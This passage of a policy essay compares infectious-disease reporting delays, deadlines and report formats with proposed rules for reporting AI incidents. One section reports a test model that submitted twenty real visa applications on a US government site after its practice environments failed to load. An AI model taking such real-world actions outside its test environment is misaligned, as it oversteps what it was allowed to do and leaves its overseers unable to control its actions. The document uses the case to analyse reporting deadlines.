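| Interval | In disease reporting | For an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Patient delay | First symptoms to seeing a doctor | The model's action to the moment somebody notices it |
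| Doctor's delay | Seeing a doctor to ordering a test | Noticing it to opening an investigation |
| Laboratory delay | Ordering the test to getting the result | Opening the investigation to deciding that the event is reportable |
| Notification delay | Result to the local health department | Decision to the regulator |
| Reporting delay | Local department to the national institute | Regulator to other governments |

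These intervals became shorter in the Netherlands after a change in the law. In December 2008 the country began to require both doctors and laboratories to notify many diseases that only one of them had previously had to notify. It also gave local health services less time to pass on reports of five diseases. For pertussis (whooping cough), the limit fell from a month to seven days. *Timeliness of infectious disease reporting, the Netherlands, 2003 to 2017* (Swaan, Wong and colleagues, 2019) analysed 144,066 notifications from before and after the change. Averaged across diseases, the median notification delay fell from 1.4 days to 0.4 and the reporting delay from 0.5 to 0.1. The time from first symptoms to laboratory confirmation, which the law did not cover, fell from 14.6 days to 13.2.

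The law probably doesn't fully explain the faster notifications, because the delay had been shrinking since 2003 and laboratories were automating their reports. The pertussis figures also show that a deadline can achieve little when it covers the wrong interval. In 2016 and 2017, 82% of pertussis notifications met the legal limit of one working day after confirmation, and 99% then reached the national institute on time. But only 1.7% reached the local health service within 4.5 days of the first symptoms, which earlier Dutch modelling had found necessary for controlling an outbreak.

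Newer measurements from other countries show the same pattern. In *Malaria reporting timeliness analysis and factors associated with delayed notification, 2018–2022, Nepal*, the median patient waited five days between first symptoms and diagnosis, and the notification went out the same day as the diagnosis. *Performance of an Electronic Sentinel Surveillance System for Bacterial Gastroenteritis*, an evaluation of a South Korean system, found that only 1.1% of reports in 2023 missed the deadline of seven days after diagnosis. It warns that this figure does not measure the time from the start of an illness to its detection.

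In the Dutch study, guidance and alerts did shorten the early intervals for some diseases. After the national institute sent out guidance on laboratory tests for psittacosis, an infection that people catch from birds, the median time to identify a case fell by 18 days. Alerts during a measles outbreak cut it by six days. In most of the other outbreaks, the alerts made no significant difference. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be better monitoring and staff who know what to look for, which a reporting deadline does not automatically produce.

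### How late is too late

A two-week delay may be harmless for one disease but make a report useless for another. *Evaluation of reporting timeliness of public health surveillance systems for infectious diseases* (Jajosky and Groseclose, 2004) therefore compares each disease's reporting delay with its incubation period, the time between infection and symptoms. It uses the incubation period as a rough stand-in for how long a patient can infect others.

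The study used about 200,000 reports of seven diseases that American states sent to the CDC between 1999 and 2001. For each report, it counted the days from the earliest recorded date, such as the onset of symptoms, to the middle of the week to which the state had assigned the case.

| Disease | Incubation period used | Median delay from onset | Reported within one incubation period |
|---|---|---|---|
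| Hepatitis A | 30 days | 23 days | 62% |
| Pertussis | 20 days | 40 days | 24% |
| Cryptosporidiosis | 7 days | 22 days | 24% |
| Meningococcal disease | 4 days | 12 days | 23% |
| *E. coli* O157:H7 | 4 days | 17 days | 15% |
| Shigellosis | 3 days | 15 days | 15% |
| Salmonellosis | 1.5 days | 17 days | 4% |

Meningococcal disease had the shortest reporting delay, but fewer than a quarter of its reports arrived within one incubation period. Hepatitis A reports took almost twice as long, yet a much larger share met that standard because the disease has a longer incubation period. Jajosky and Groseclose concluded that the national data were timely enough for following trends and allocating money. Only the hepatitis A data seemed timely enough for finding an outbreak across several states while officials could still act.

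The national medians also hide large differences between states. For meningococcal disease, the median delay from the laboratory result was two days in one state and 117 in another. The figures are approximate because the CDC's database had no field for the date a report arrived. Jajosky and Groseclose also had to leave out 26% of the reports, including any with an apparent delay of zero or less, which may have made the system look slower than it was.

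Reporting probably improved between 1987 and 1999–2001. Jajosky and Groseclose compare their results with those of Birkhead and colleagues (1991), who measured national delays in data from 1987. In 1987 bacterial meningitis had the shortest median delay of the diseases studied, at 20 days. By 1999–2001 the median delays for hepatitis A, salmonellosis and shigellosis were 10, 5 and 8 days shorter than in 1987. The two studies used different methods, so some of the improvement may not be real.

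The incubation period is only a rough test, and a Dutch group replaced it with a direct estimate of how many infections a delay allows. Bonačić Marinović, Swaan and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Reporting Timeliness to Improve Outbreak Control*, assumed that officials trace a patient's contacts and stop them infecting anyone else at the moment the patient's case is reported. The model then estimates the proportion of the contacts' expected infections that have already happened by that time, called PIR2. If R is the average number of people whom one case infects, the outbreak shrinks when

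R × PIR2 < 1.

Hepatitis A and measles both had a median reporting delay of about nine days in the Netherlands, but that was fast enough only for hepatitis A. Multiplying hepatitis A's reproduction number (R), about 3.3, by its PIR2 of 0.145 gives roughly 0.5. For measles, an R of 8 and a PIR2 of 0.42 give 3.4, and the median delay would have to fall to five days to control an outbreak.

The model also shows where faster reporting is worthwhile. Cutting one day from the delay would reduce PIR2 by about 13% for measles but by less than 1% for pertussis, whose median delay would have to fall from 41 days to 4.5. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that every contact is traced instantly, which no health department can do. They also assume that every case is reported. In the model, no reporting speed can control a measles outbreak if more than 12% of cases go unreported.

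Few systems pass this kind of test. A 2018 review by Swaan and colleagues included 39 studies that had set their own time limit, and in 11 of them at least 80% of notifications met it. When the reviewers instead applied limits based on the Dutch model, no study met them.

### Tiered deadlines and the 7-1-7 target

Many countries set shorter deadlines for more dangerous diseases. Dutch doctors and laboratories must report polio, SARS and a few others as soon as they suspect them, but have one working day after confirmation to report most other diseases. Thailand allows three hours for 13 dangerous diseases, including plague and Ebola, and seven days for 57 others.

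Tiered deadlines leave out the time before anyone recognises the disease. The 7-1-7 target, which public health researchers proposed in 2021, includes that time. Under this target, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day of detection, and complete a set of early response actions, such as starting an investigation and getting laboratory confirmation, within seven days of notification. For a disease that is not normally present, emergence is the day the first known patient fell ill, so officials usually have to work it out afterwards.

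Three studies have measured how often countries meet the target. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026) studied Liberia after it had adopted the target, and *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) did the same for Thailand.

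| | Five countries, 2018–22 | Liberia, 2024–25 | Thailand, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 41 | 134 | 1,435 |
| Detected within 7 days | 54% | 71% | 85% |
| Notified within 1 day | 71% | 98% | 73% |
| Response complete within 7 days | 49% | 59% | 83% |
| Met all three | 27% | 43% | 50% |

The columns can't be used to rank the countries, because officials in the five-country study chose which events to include, and 61% of the Liberian events were mpox. Within each study, though, the separate targets show which steps are slow. In Thailand, officials notified 95% of the dangerous diseases within a day of detecting them but detected only 71% within a week. A three-hour reporting rule can't help with a case that nobody has recognised. In the five-country study, the most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not know or suspect the disease.

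A detection target works differently from a legal deadline. A government can't sensibly fine a clinic for failing to report an outbreak the clinic hasn't detected, but it can measure how long clinics take to detect outbreaks and spend money where they are slowest. AI reporting laws have deadlines but no equivalent of the seven-day target for detecting outbreaks.

### Twenty visa applications and the AI deadlines

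In May 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing submitted a visa application through the US State Department's public website. In August it submitted 19 more. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the applications were incomplete and that the model submitted them after practice environments failed to load. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department had not processed any of the applications, and an official said that the model had not compromised the department's systems.

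The next day Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes the submission of a sensitive form on a real website but does not name the agency. It rates the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that reviews of test transcripts revealed the pattern.

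The applications caused none of the deaths, injuries or other grave harms that trigger reporting under current laws, and some of those laws do not yet apply to anyone. The dates are still useful for comparing the deadlines. The table treats every rule as if it applied and starts each clock on 25 September, a date chosen to represent "late September".

| Rule | Limit | What starts the clock | Last day to report |
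|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, most incidents | 15 days | Developer discovers the incident | 10 October |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Developer discovers that the incident poses this risk | 26 September |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Developer determines that an incident occurred | 28 September |
| Article 73, most incidents | 15 days | Provider, or in some cases deployer, becomes aware | 10 October |
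| Article 73, a death | 10 days | As above | 5 October |
| Article 73, critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 days | Provider becomes aware | 27 September |
| Article 55 and code of practice, harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Provider learns that its model was involved | 10 October |
| Article 55 and code, a death | 10 days | As above | 5 October |
| Article 55 and code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above | 30 September |
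| Article 55 and code, critical infrastructure | 2 days | As above | 27 September |

Article 55 itself requires a report "without undue delay", and the figures listed for it come from the code of practice. The limits listed for Article 73 are maximums, because a provider must report immediately once it has established that a causal link is reasonably likely. The starting point listed for the RAISE Act comes from the description Governor Kathy Hochul's office gave when she signed it. If a deadline runs from when a company "determines" that an incident has occurred, the company has some control over the date, since a cautious legal team can take weeks to make that determination.

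A report on 8 October would have met all the 15-day limits and missed the others. But it would have come 130 to 160 days after the May application and 38 to 68 days after the August ones. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened, and SB 53's deadline runs only from when a company knows. If Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts until March 2027, it could have reported two weeks after the review and still complied.

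After this disclosure, the White House task force demanded that AI companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models". Curi and colleagues note that it did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to do so. The task force also did not define when the clock starts. An official might count from the incident itself, while a company would count from when it discovered the incident.

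#### Starting the clock at the event

The legal deadline could instead run from the event. SB 53 counts from discovery, but a California Assembly analysis of the bill describes the limit as 15 days "of the incident". Under that wording, the deadline for reporting the May application would have passed by mid-June, more than three months before Anthropic knew about it.

Romania requires doctors to report pertussis within five days of the first symptoms, but *Post-Pandemic Resurgence of Pertussis in Southeastern Romania, 2024* found that 88.5% of notifications were late. The median patient gave a specimen 11 days after falling ill, and the notification followed the same day. Doctors rarely suspect pertussis in its first week or two, so most of them could not have met the deadline however fast they worked.

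An event-based deadline would have a worse effect on AI developers, because a company that found an old incident in its logs would already be in breach and so would have a reason to stop looking. It seems better to keep the legal deadline running from discovery and require developers to look for incidents, for example by reviewing transcripts within a fixed number of days whenever a model under test has live access to the internet. Each report should also give the dates of the event, its discovery, the decision that it was reportable and the report itself. The Dutch researchers could not separate the delays of patients, doctors and laboratories because the law did not require anyone to record the dates.

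AI developers can often time the start of an incident more precisely than health officials can, because a log can record a model's action to the second, while patients often can't remember when they first felt ill. But under the 7-1-7 definitions, an outbreak is detected when any system first records it. By that standard, the visa applications would count as detected immediately if the logs recorded them as they happened, although nobody at the company knew. An AI version of the target would have to count detection from when a person or a monitoring tool flags the record as a problem.

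### The incubation period of an AI failure

The disease studies judge a delay by what happens while officials wait. AI incidents have no incubation period, and a flaw doesn't usually spread from one model to another as measles spreads between children. Every copy of a model has the same flaw from the day the developer deploys it, so a closer comparison is the contaminated polio vaccine of 1955, where the danger grew with each dose given.

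The nearest equivalent is probably the time until the next step that would expose more people to the same failure. That step might be releasing the model publicly, giving it new tools, running more copies or using it to build its successor. In the visa case, the next step was a repetition of the failure. The first application was in May and the other 19 were in August, at least two months later. If Anthropic had discovered the first by mid-July, even a report on the fifteenth day would have come before the others. The company could have prevented them by acting on its own discovery, without waiting for a regulator. The report matters more to other developers whose models might do the same thing.

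Some of these periods are known in advance. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will now wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones. If a monitoring tool flagged a serious failure on the first day of that wait, a developer that used all of California's 15 days would report it on day 16, when the model could already be helping to build its successor. Anthropic also advocates a legal restriction of 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). With a 60-day wait, a 15-day deadline would require the developer to report any failure it discovered in the first 45 days by the end of the wait.

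Some AI incidents leave almost no time for containment. Someone who steals a model's weights can copy them within hours, and nobody can recall the copies. A 15-day reporting deadline is far too long for a theft, and even a report within 24 hours may come too late to contain it, although it could still warn likely targets.

This suggests basing the tiers partly on whether the same model is still running with the same access. The EU's limits depend mainly on the kind of harm that has already occurred, so a provider has ten days to report a death but two to report a disruption of critical infrastructure. For a regulator trying to prevent the next incident, a report is urgent if the model is still running with the same access, even when the first event did little damage. If the developer has shut the model down, a delay matters less. An AI developer can therefore lengthen the equivalent of the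 incubation period by pausing a release or removing a tool, whereas a health department can't lengthen the incubation period of measles.

### A quick first report or a complete one

Short deadlines force people to report before they know much. The usual argument against them is that early reports are often wrong, so a regulator may waste time on a false alarm or announce something that later proves untrue. A company also has reason to fear that its early guesses will be used against it in a lawsuit. A fuller report is more useful to anyone trying to learn why a system failed, and some causes take weeks to find.

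Disease systems mostly accept these drawbacks, as the CDC does when it takes provisional data from the states. But Jajosky and Groseclose note that some states send only confirmed cases, which usually means waiting for laboratory results and delays the national data. Waiting can also make a report useless for controlling an outbreak. *Gastroenteritis Outbreaks after Contamination of Water Supply Systems*, a study of outbreaks in Greece between 2004 and 2023, found that authorities received six reports after the last recorded patient had fallen ill.

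The case for a quick first report seems stronger for AI incidents, provided the law requires a second one. Some facts are available almost at once, even if the cause is unknown, such as which model was involved, which outside systems it reached, whether it is still running and whom the developer has warned. The Dutch experience suggests that a short deadline works well for passing on information the reporter already has, and a first report should require only that.

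Current rules partly follow this approach. Article 73 of the EU AI Act lets a provider send an incomplete report first but sets no deadline for the complete one. The code of practice for general-purpose models calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. California's SB 53 lets a developer amend a report when it learns more but does not require it to, so a developer could meet the 15-day deadline with a thin report and never add to it.

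A two-stage rule would work better. The first report would be due within two or three days for failures that could recur, and the full account by a fixed date. Regulators would have to mark early reports as provisional and revise their counts as the full accounts arrived. The first deadline could be longer if the developer had already shut the model down, since the main reason to hurry is to warn people while the failure can still happen to them.

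## Choosing the fields and a common format

A first report due within two or three days can contain only what the reporter already knows, so the form should have few fields. American disease reporting uses a small set of fields for every disease and adds others where a disease requires them. AI incident reporting formats differ widely in which fields they require, and some make even the date of the incident optional.

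### How a disease report is built

When a state notifies the CDC of a case, the core of the message includes the patient's age, sex, race and place of residence, but not their name. It also includes the disease, the date of onset, and whether the patient was hospitalized or died. For measles, an extension adds fields such as vaccination history and the source of infection. States can report a disease that has no extension using only the core fields, so they can start reporting a newly listed disease before specialists have agreed what else to ask.

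Most fields contain codes. Measles is 10140 in every state's messages, and laboratory tests and organisms have codes from standard lists. The CDC's computers can therefore add up cases from 50 states without anyone having to interpret each state's wording.

Each case also has an identifier, which the state's system assigns, and two kinds of status. One is the grade of the case, such as probable or confirmed, and the other shows whether the notification is preliminary, final or a correction. When investigators learn more, the state resends the whole record under the same identifier, and the new version replaces the old one. Without the identifier, the CDC could count a correction as a second case.

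### From six states to a standard message

In 1984 six states began a trial of sending individual case records to the CDC by computer, and all 50 states had joined by 1989. They used a common record format with a short set of core fields and extra fields for some diseases. But the format was specific to this system, and each state had to convert its own data into it.

Around 2000, the CDC began promoting messages based on HL7, a standard that hospitals already used to exchange data between computers. In the mid-2010s it started moving states to a new generation of these messages, largely one disease at a time. Specialists had to agree on the fields for each disease, and then every state had to match its database to those fields and test the result. In the early 2020s, more than 35 years after the trial, some states were still sending data on some diseases in older formats.

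States still differ in the diseases they make reportable, the software they use, the extra questions they ask and the disease-specific messages they have adopted. With a standard message, states can keep these differences and translate their data into one common format.

A field that designers leave out can stay missing for a long time, like the date of arrival that Jajosky and Groseclose could not find in the CDC's database. This is a reason for AI regulators to agree on a core set of fields before many of them build databases. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, the British notice of a proposed international standard, also argues for agreeing early, on the grounds that aligning separate national formats later would be much harder.

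### Which fields arrive empty

People may leave a field on a form blank. Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *Coronavirus Disease 2019 Case Surveillance*, analysed the individual records of 1.32 million confirmed COVID-19 cases that the CDC had received by the end of May 2020. Of these records, 45% included race and ethnicity, and only 22% had enough information about underlying health conditions.

Among the patients whose ethnicity was known, 33% were Hispanic. The share among all patients would be 15% if none of the others were Hispanic and 70% if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but the data alone can't rule them out. Officials needed the figure to decide where to send tests and staff.

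The fields left empty depend partly on who is reporting. A laboratory knows the specimen, the test and the result, but it usually doesn't meet the patient. In June 2020 the federal government told laboratories to include race and ethnicity with COVID-19 results, but a laboratory can pass on only what the clinic wrote on the order. Making a field compulsory works badly if the person filling in the form doesn't have the answer. Someone at the health department then has to call the clinic, and if the patient's telephone number is missing, contact tracing can't start until they do.

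Those involved in an AI incident also know different things about it. The developer knows which version was running, the organisation using the system often knows who lost money, and the person harmed may know only that a chatbot did something wrong. A form should therefore require different fields from different reporters.

### The AI formats, field by field

The OECD's framework is the basis for two technical standards, one published and one still in draft. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) collects 88 possible criteria from four existing resources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. It keeps the ten that appear in at least three of the four and adds 19 to fill gaps.

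Seven of the framework's 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the developer, and the name and version of the system are optional. This makes sense for a form that anyone may fill in, since a member of the public may not know the version. But the form already includes the submitter's relation to the incident, so it could require the version from people who work for the developer. Perset and colleagues allow other users of the framework to make more criteria mandatory.

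ETSI, a European standards body, turned the 29 criteria into a machine-readable record in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026). The record adds a field for the format version, which brings the number of required fields to eight. Its code lists need checking before use. The severity list includes "incident" twice and omits the OECD's highest grade, "disaster", and the task list omits content generation, which would be the obvious code for a deepfake. The printed schema also lacks several commas, so software can't read it without repairs.

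The EU has one template for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models. The draft for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has the best administrative section of any of these formats. It includes the dates when the incident happened, when it was detected, when the provider realised it was reportable and when it was reported, which together would show where a delay arose. It also has five report types, including a final report concluding that the incident was not reportable. But the form seems to treat an AI system much like a medical device, with fields for a serial number, a batch number and a firmware version, and none for the system's autonomy, configuration or logs.

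The Commission published the template for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, and its fields follow the industry's code of practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists nine items. The first seven belong in the initial report and include the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the material that shows its involvement. A root-cause analysis and any related patterns, such as data on near misses, can come later. The law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which suggests that the template has none.

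| Field | OECD and ETSI | EU draft, high-risk systems | EU code, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident number | No | Yes, from the receiving authority | Not among the nine items |
| Report status | No | Yes | Not among the nine items |
| Date of incident | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| Country | Optional | Yes, through the receiving authority | Not among the nine items |
| Version | Optional | Yes | Yes, since "model" means the relevant version |
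| Configuration | No | No | Partly, in the root-cause analysis |
| Autonomy | Optional, four levels | No | No |
| Logs or other evidence | Supporting material, required | No | Description of available material |
| Other authorities told | No | Yes | Not among the nine items |

The AI Incident Database (AIID) had 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, by its founder (McGregor, 2026). It first records each incident's date and the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. More detailed classification comes later, using two schemes that have 70 and 18 criteria by the OECD's count. Few reporters would answer 88 questions, but a trained annotator can answer many of them from the incident's description.

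*AI Incidents*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) (Dixon and Frase, 2025), proposes standard components for mandatory reports that would also inform voluntary and citizen reports. This is closer to the disease model than the OECD's approach is, because the best-informed reporters set the standard and others supply what they can.

An international standard may bring these formats together. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* describes a working draft that, in May 2026, had 36 data elements, covered near misses and aimed to stay compatible with the OECD framework. The standard's target date is 19 October 2027, about six weeks before Article 73 seems to start applying to the first high-risk systems. If the standard is late, authorities will have to build their databases without it.

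### Recognising the same incident twice

Suppose regulators in Ireland and the Netherlands each receive a report about the same failure. If the reports contain only the OECD's mandatory fields, one might be titled "Chatbot refund errors" and the other "Assistant misdirects payments", with both listing economic harm. Neither report has to include a date, a developer or a system name, so the regulators could easily count the failure as two incidents.

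The EU's high-risk draft gives them a much better chance. Both reports would include the system's name, software version and incident dates, and its registration number in the EU's database if it has one. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) proposes linking incident reports to public registers of AI systems in general, so that investigators can follow a system through its whole life. But a registration number only identifies the system, and a widely used system may have many incidents.

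None of these formats includes an incident number that stays the same from one authority to another. In the EU draft, each authority assigns its own. The draft has a field for other authorities that have already received a report but no space for their reference numbers, which would be easy to add.

A better solution is for the developer to give each incident a number and put it on every report to every authority. An AI developer can do this because it usually knows which reports it has sent. Disease systems can't rely on this method because two doctors may report the same patient without knowing about each other, so health departments match records by name and date of birth. Regulators would still have to match reports from users and journalists by developer, system, date and country, since those reports would not have the number. The code of practice lets a company put several similar incidents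 in one report, so each incident in the report should have its own number.

A shared filing system would go further. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents in digital products through a single EU platform. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains that one notification goes to the agency, the manufacturer's national cybersecurity team, and the teams in other countries where the product is available. AI incident reporting has no comparable platform. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) describes a way to make separate incident collections discoverable to one another, which helps a regulator find another collection but does not match incidents across collections.

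### A first report in ten fields

The report below describes an invented incident. A company called Tellan supplies a customer-service agent to online shops, and the agent sends refunds to the wrong customers' accounts. Current AI laws probably would not require this report, because the use is not high-risk and the losses are small, but the same fields would work for a more serious failure.

| Field | First report | Decision it serves |
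|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident number and status | TEL-2026-031; initial report; probable | Open a new file or update an old one? |
| 2. Contact and other authorities told | Tellan's duty officer; Irish data protection authority, with its reference number | Whom to call, and who takes the lead? |
| 3. Dates | Began 3 November 2026; noticed 9 November; judged reportable 10 November; reported 11 November | Was the report on time, and where did the delay arise? |
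| 4. System and version | Tellan Assist 5.2, with the exact version of the underlying model | Who else runs the same thing? |
| 5. Configuration | Instructions, revision 41; refund tool 2.3, installed 3 November | Which part should be switched off? |
| 6. Actions allowed without approval | Refunds of up to €200 each, with no daily limit | Would a human check or a lower limit contain it? |
| 7. Event and harm so far | 212 refunds, worth €18,640, sent to the wrong customers; none recovered | How many staff should work on it? |
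| 8. Places and organisations affected | One shop's customers in Ireland and the Netherlands; 14 other shops have the same tool | Which regulators and companies need a warning? |
| 9. Current state | Tool off at the affected shop; still on at the 14 others | Must someone act today? |
| 10. Records kept | Conversations and tool actions since 10 October; automatic deletion stopped on 9 November | Is an order to preserve evidence necessary? |

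The fields on version, configuration, autonomy and logs have no close equivalent in a disease report. Laboratories can record the genetic type of a measles virus, but a health department can act without knowing it, because the response to measles is much the same for every type. An update can change how an AI system behaves, so if a report names only the product, nobody can tell whether the failure affects last week's version, this week's or both.

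The model version isn't enough either, because changes to an agent's instructions, connected tools or stored memory can alter what it does while the model stays the same. In the Tellan case, the refund tool changed on 3 November but the model did not, so a regulator who looked only at the model would be checking the wrong component.

The OECD's four levels of autonomy range from a system that only supports a human to one that acts with no human involved. Tellan's agent would be at the top level, but so would an agent that could empty the shop's bank account. A list of the actions an agent can take without approval, and any limits on them, is more useful to someone deciding how to contain a failure.

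The logs are urgent because Tellan usually deletes them after 30 days. The records of the first wrong refunds would be gone in early December, possibly before anyone had found the cause. The first report need only confirm that the logs exist and state what period they cover and who holds them. Attaching them would send customers' personal data to an office that may not need it. A common logging format would make the logs easier to use later. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes an international standard for such a format, which is now at the final-draft stage.

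A company may not know some of these answers within two days. Tellan, for example, might have to ask the model's developer for the exact version. The form should allow "not yet known" as an answer, because a blank could also mean that someone skipped the question. The code of practice similarly requires companies to state in the report what information they do not yet have.

### What can wait for the follow-up

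Several other facts matter but would not change what a regulator does in the first few days:

- the root cause, with the inputs and outputs that led to the failure;
- the final number of people affected and the amount recovered;
- steps to reproduce the failure;
- earlier near misses that now look related;
- permanent corrections and any change to the risk assessment;
- codes for industry, business function and the OECD's AI principles, which the regulator's staff can add themselves.

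The common format should also allow extra fields for particular kinds of incident. A report on a stolen model needs questions about who had access to it, while a report on a biased hiring tool needs the numbers of applicants accepted and rejected in each group. Putting both sets of questions on every form would leave most of the fields empty.

A follow-up report should use the same incident number and replace the earlier version, as in disease reporting, but the regulator should keep the earlier one on file. If Tellan first reports 212 wrong refunds and later finds 900, the published count should still show one incident, and investigators should be able to see when the company learned the larger figure.

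## Cutting the work of reporting and adding a second reporter

People won't send even a ten-field form if they don't know about it, don't have time, or assume somebody else has already reported. Surveys of doctors have found all three problems for decades. Health departments have tried teaching doctors the rules, but some of their largest measured gains in reporting came from requiring laboratories to report the same cases and having computers send the reports. AI has no equivalent of these laboratories, so a regulator has to find other parties that see an incident but didn't cause it.

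### Why doctors leave cases unreported

In 1987 Vermont's health department surveyed 192 primary care doctors, and only 18% said they always reported notifiable diseases. Among the rest, 66% assumed that the laboratory would report, 40% had no copy of the list of diseases, and 29% did not know that they had to report, according to *The Surveillance of Communicable Disease in Vermont* by Schramm, Vogt and Mamolen. Only about a tenth complained that reporting took too long.

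Time mattered far more in the West Bank. Tuffaha, Johansson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 223 doctors there for *Barriers to disease notification among primary healthcare physicians in West Bank, Palestine*. About 60% cited lack of time or a heavy workload, 38% were unsure which diseases to report, and 61% wrongly believed they needed a laboratory result first. An AI company that waits to find the root cause before it reports would make much the same mistake.

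Doctors may also disagree about who is responsible for reporting. *Notifiable disease reporting among public sector physicians in Nigeria* found that 48% of doctors named hospital authorities as responsible for telling the government about epidemic diseases, while 34% named physicians. In a company, an engineer, a lawyer and a safety team could each assume that one of the others will report an incident.

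These answers suggest that doctors need training, but knowing the rules may not be enough. In *Private doctors' practices, knowledge, and attitude to reporting of communicable diseases*, Tan, Yeh and colleagues (2009) analyzed questionnaires from 1,093 private doctors in Taiwan. Only 40% knew that measles was reportable. But the 66 doctors who had diagnosed a reportable disease and never reported one knew the list of reportable diseases about as well as those who had reported. They differed more in how they saw the work of reporting, and 42% of them said they were usually too busy to report, compared with 23% of the doctors who had reported. Most of them said a simpler procedure would make them more willing to report.

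A study by the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health compared doctors' reports with laboratory records and found that doctors had not reported 89% of the cases. It also concluded that doctors' attitudes affected reporting more than their knowledge did. Part of that attitude is fear of liability or publicity, which a shorter form can't remove, but a health department can still make reporting easier. CDC's *Lesson 5*, a training text, recommends simple forms, telephone reports, automatic transfer of laboratory data and, where it is worth the expense, having the department's own staff contact doctors to ask about cases.

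### Making the laboratory report too

Vermont made laboratory reporting mandatory after a study in 1980 found that doctors were missing many cases. In 1986 and 1987, laboratories sent the first report for 71% of 1,636 confirmed cases of selected diseases, and doctors' offices sent it for 10%. The legal duty was not the only reason laboratories reported so many cases, because the department also contacted the state's 23 laboratories every week. Doing the same with the roughly 700 primary care doctors on the state's list would have been much harder.

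Having a second reporter led to 399 duplicate reports over the two years, and one staff member identified them by name, disease and date. Schramm and colleagues thought duplicates could be a burden in a larger state, but that the extra cases might justify that burden.

Laboratories were much less useful when speed mattered most. They sent only a quarter of the first reports of measles, pertussis, meningococcal infections and invasive *Haemophilus influenzae* disease, because a doctor or nurse can suspect these diseases before a test result comes back. In *An Evaluation of Mandatory Communicable Disease Reporting in North Carolina*, Vavalle (2010) explains that the state added laboratories in 1998 to complement doctors, not replace them. A positive syphilis test, for example, still needs a doctor's interpretation. Vavalle also notes that nobody had comprehensively measured how much reporting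 improved when both had to report.

A laboratory can't report a patient who is never tested. The CDC text describes a study of shigellosis, a bacterial gut infection, in the United States in 1975. Of every 100 infected people, 28 saw a doctor, nine gave a sample, seven tested positive, and the local health department heard about six. If laboratories had reported every positive test, the department would have heard about seven. Any second reporter for AI incidents would have the same limit, since it can report only the incidents that reach it.

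### What automation added, and what it got wrong

Three American studies compared electronic laboratory reports with paper reports of the same diseases in the same period.

| | Hawaii, 1998 | Pittsburgh area, 2000 | Indianapolis, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of electronic reports | 3 commercial laboratories | 8 hospital laboratories | 9 hospitals |
| Coverage | 5 laboratory findings, 5 months | 10 organisms, 11 months | 53 conditions, 3 months |
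| Gain in reports | 2.3 times as many | No significant gain | 4.4 times as many |
| Gain in time | 4 to 5 days | 4 days (median) | 7.9 days (average) |

The Hawaii figures come from Paul Effler of the state health department, whose early results appear in CDC's *Electronic Reporting of Laboratory Information for Public Health* (1999). The state kept using paper reports while it tested the electronic system, so the two could be compared. Salmonellosis reports rose by about 60% and shigellosis reports doubled, with larger increases for less familiar infections. The electronic reports were also more complete, with 76% of 24 fields filled in, compared with 60% on paper.

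But only 74% of Hawaii's daily transmissions arrived on time, and one cause of failure was an unplugged computer. Over five months, about 12% of the 11,000 records (some 1,300) were negative results, findings that nobody had to report, or other errors, and cleaning them took considerable staff time.

*A Comparison of the Completeness and Timeliness of Automated Electronic Laboratory Reporting* (Overhage, Grannis and McDonald, 2008) matched reports from a network of hospital computers in Indianapolis with those the county health department had received on paper. The electronic system found 4,625 of 4,785 separate reports, and the paper system found 944. The study puts the gain at 4.4 times, but these counts give 4.9.

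Some of those extra reports were not cases. All 22 rubella reports were routine immunity tests of pregnant women, and software that misread the names of organisms produced four false reports of Ebola. The time saved also varied. Chlamydia made up 363 of the 601 cases for which the study gives the timing by disease, and its electronic reports came ten days sooner on average. Shigellosis spreads easily, so earlier reports could help stop an outbreak, but the average gain was zero. The network sent only final results, so when a hospital forwarded a sample to the state laboratory for further tests, the state could learn of the infection before the automatic report arrived.

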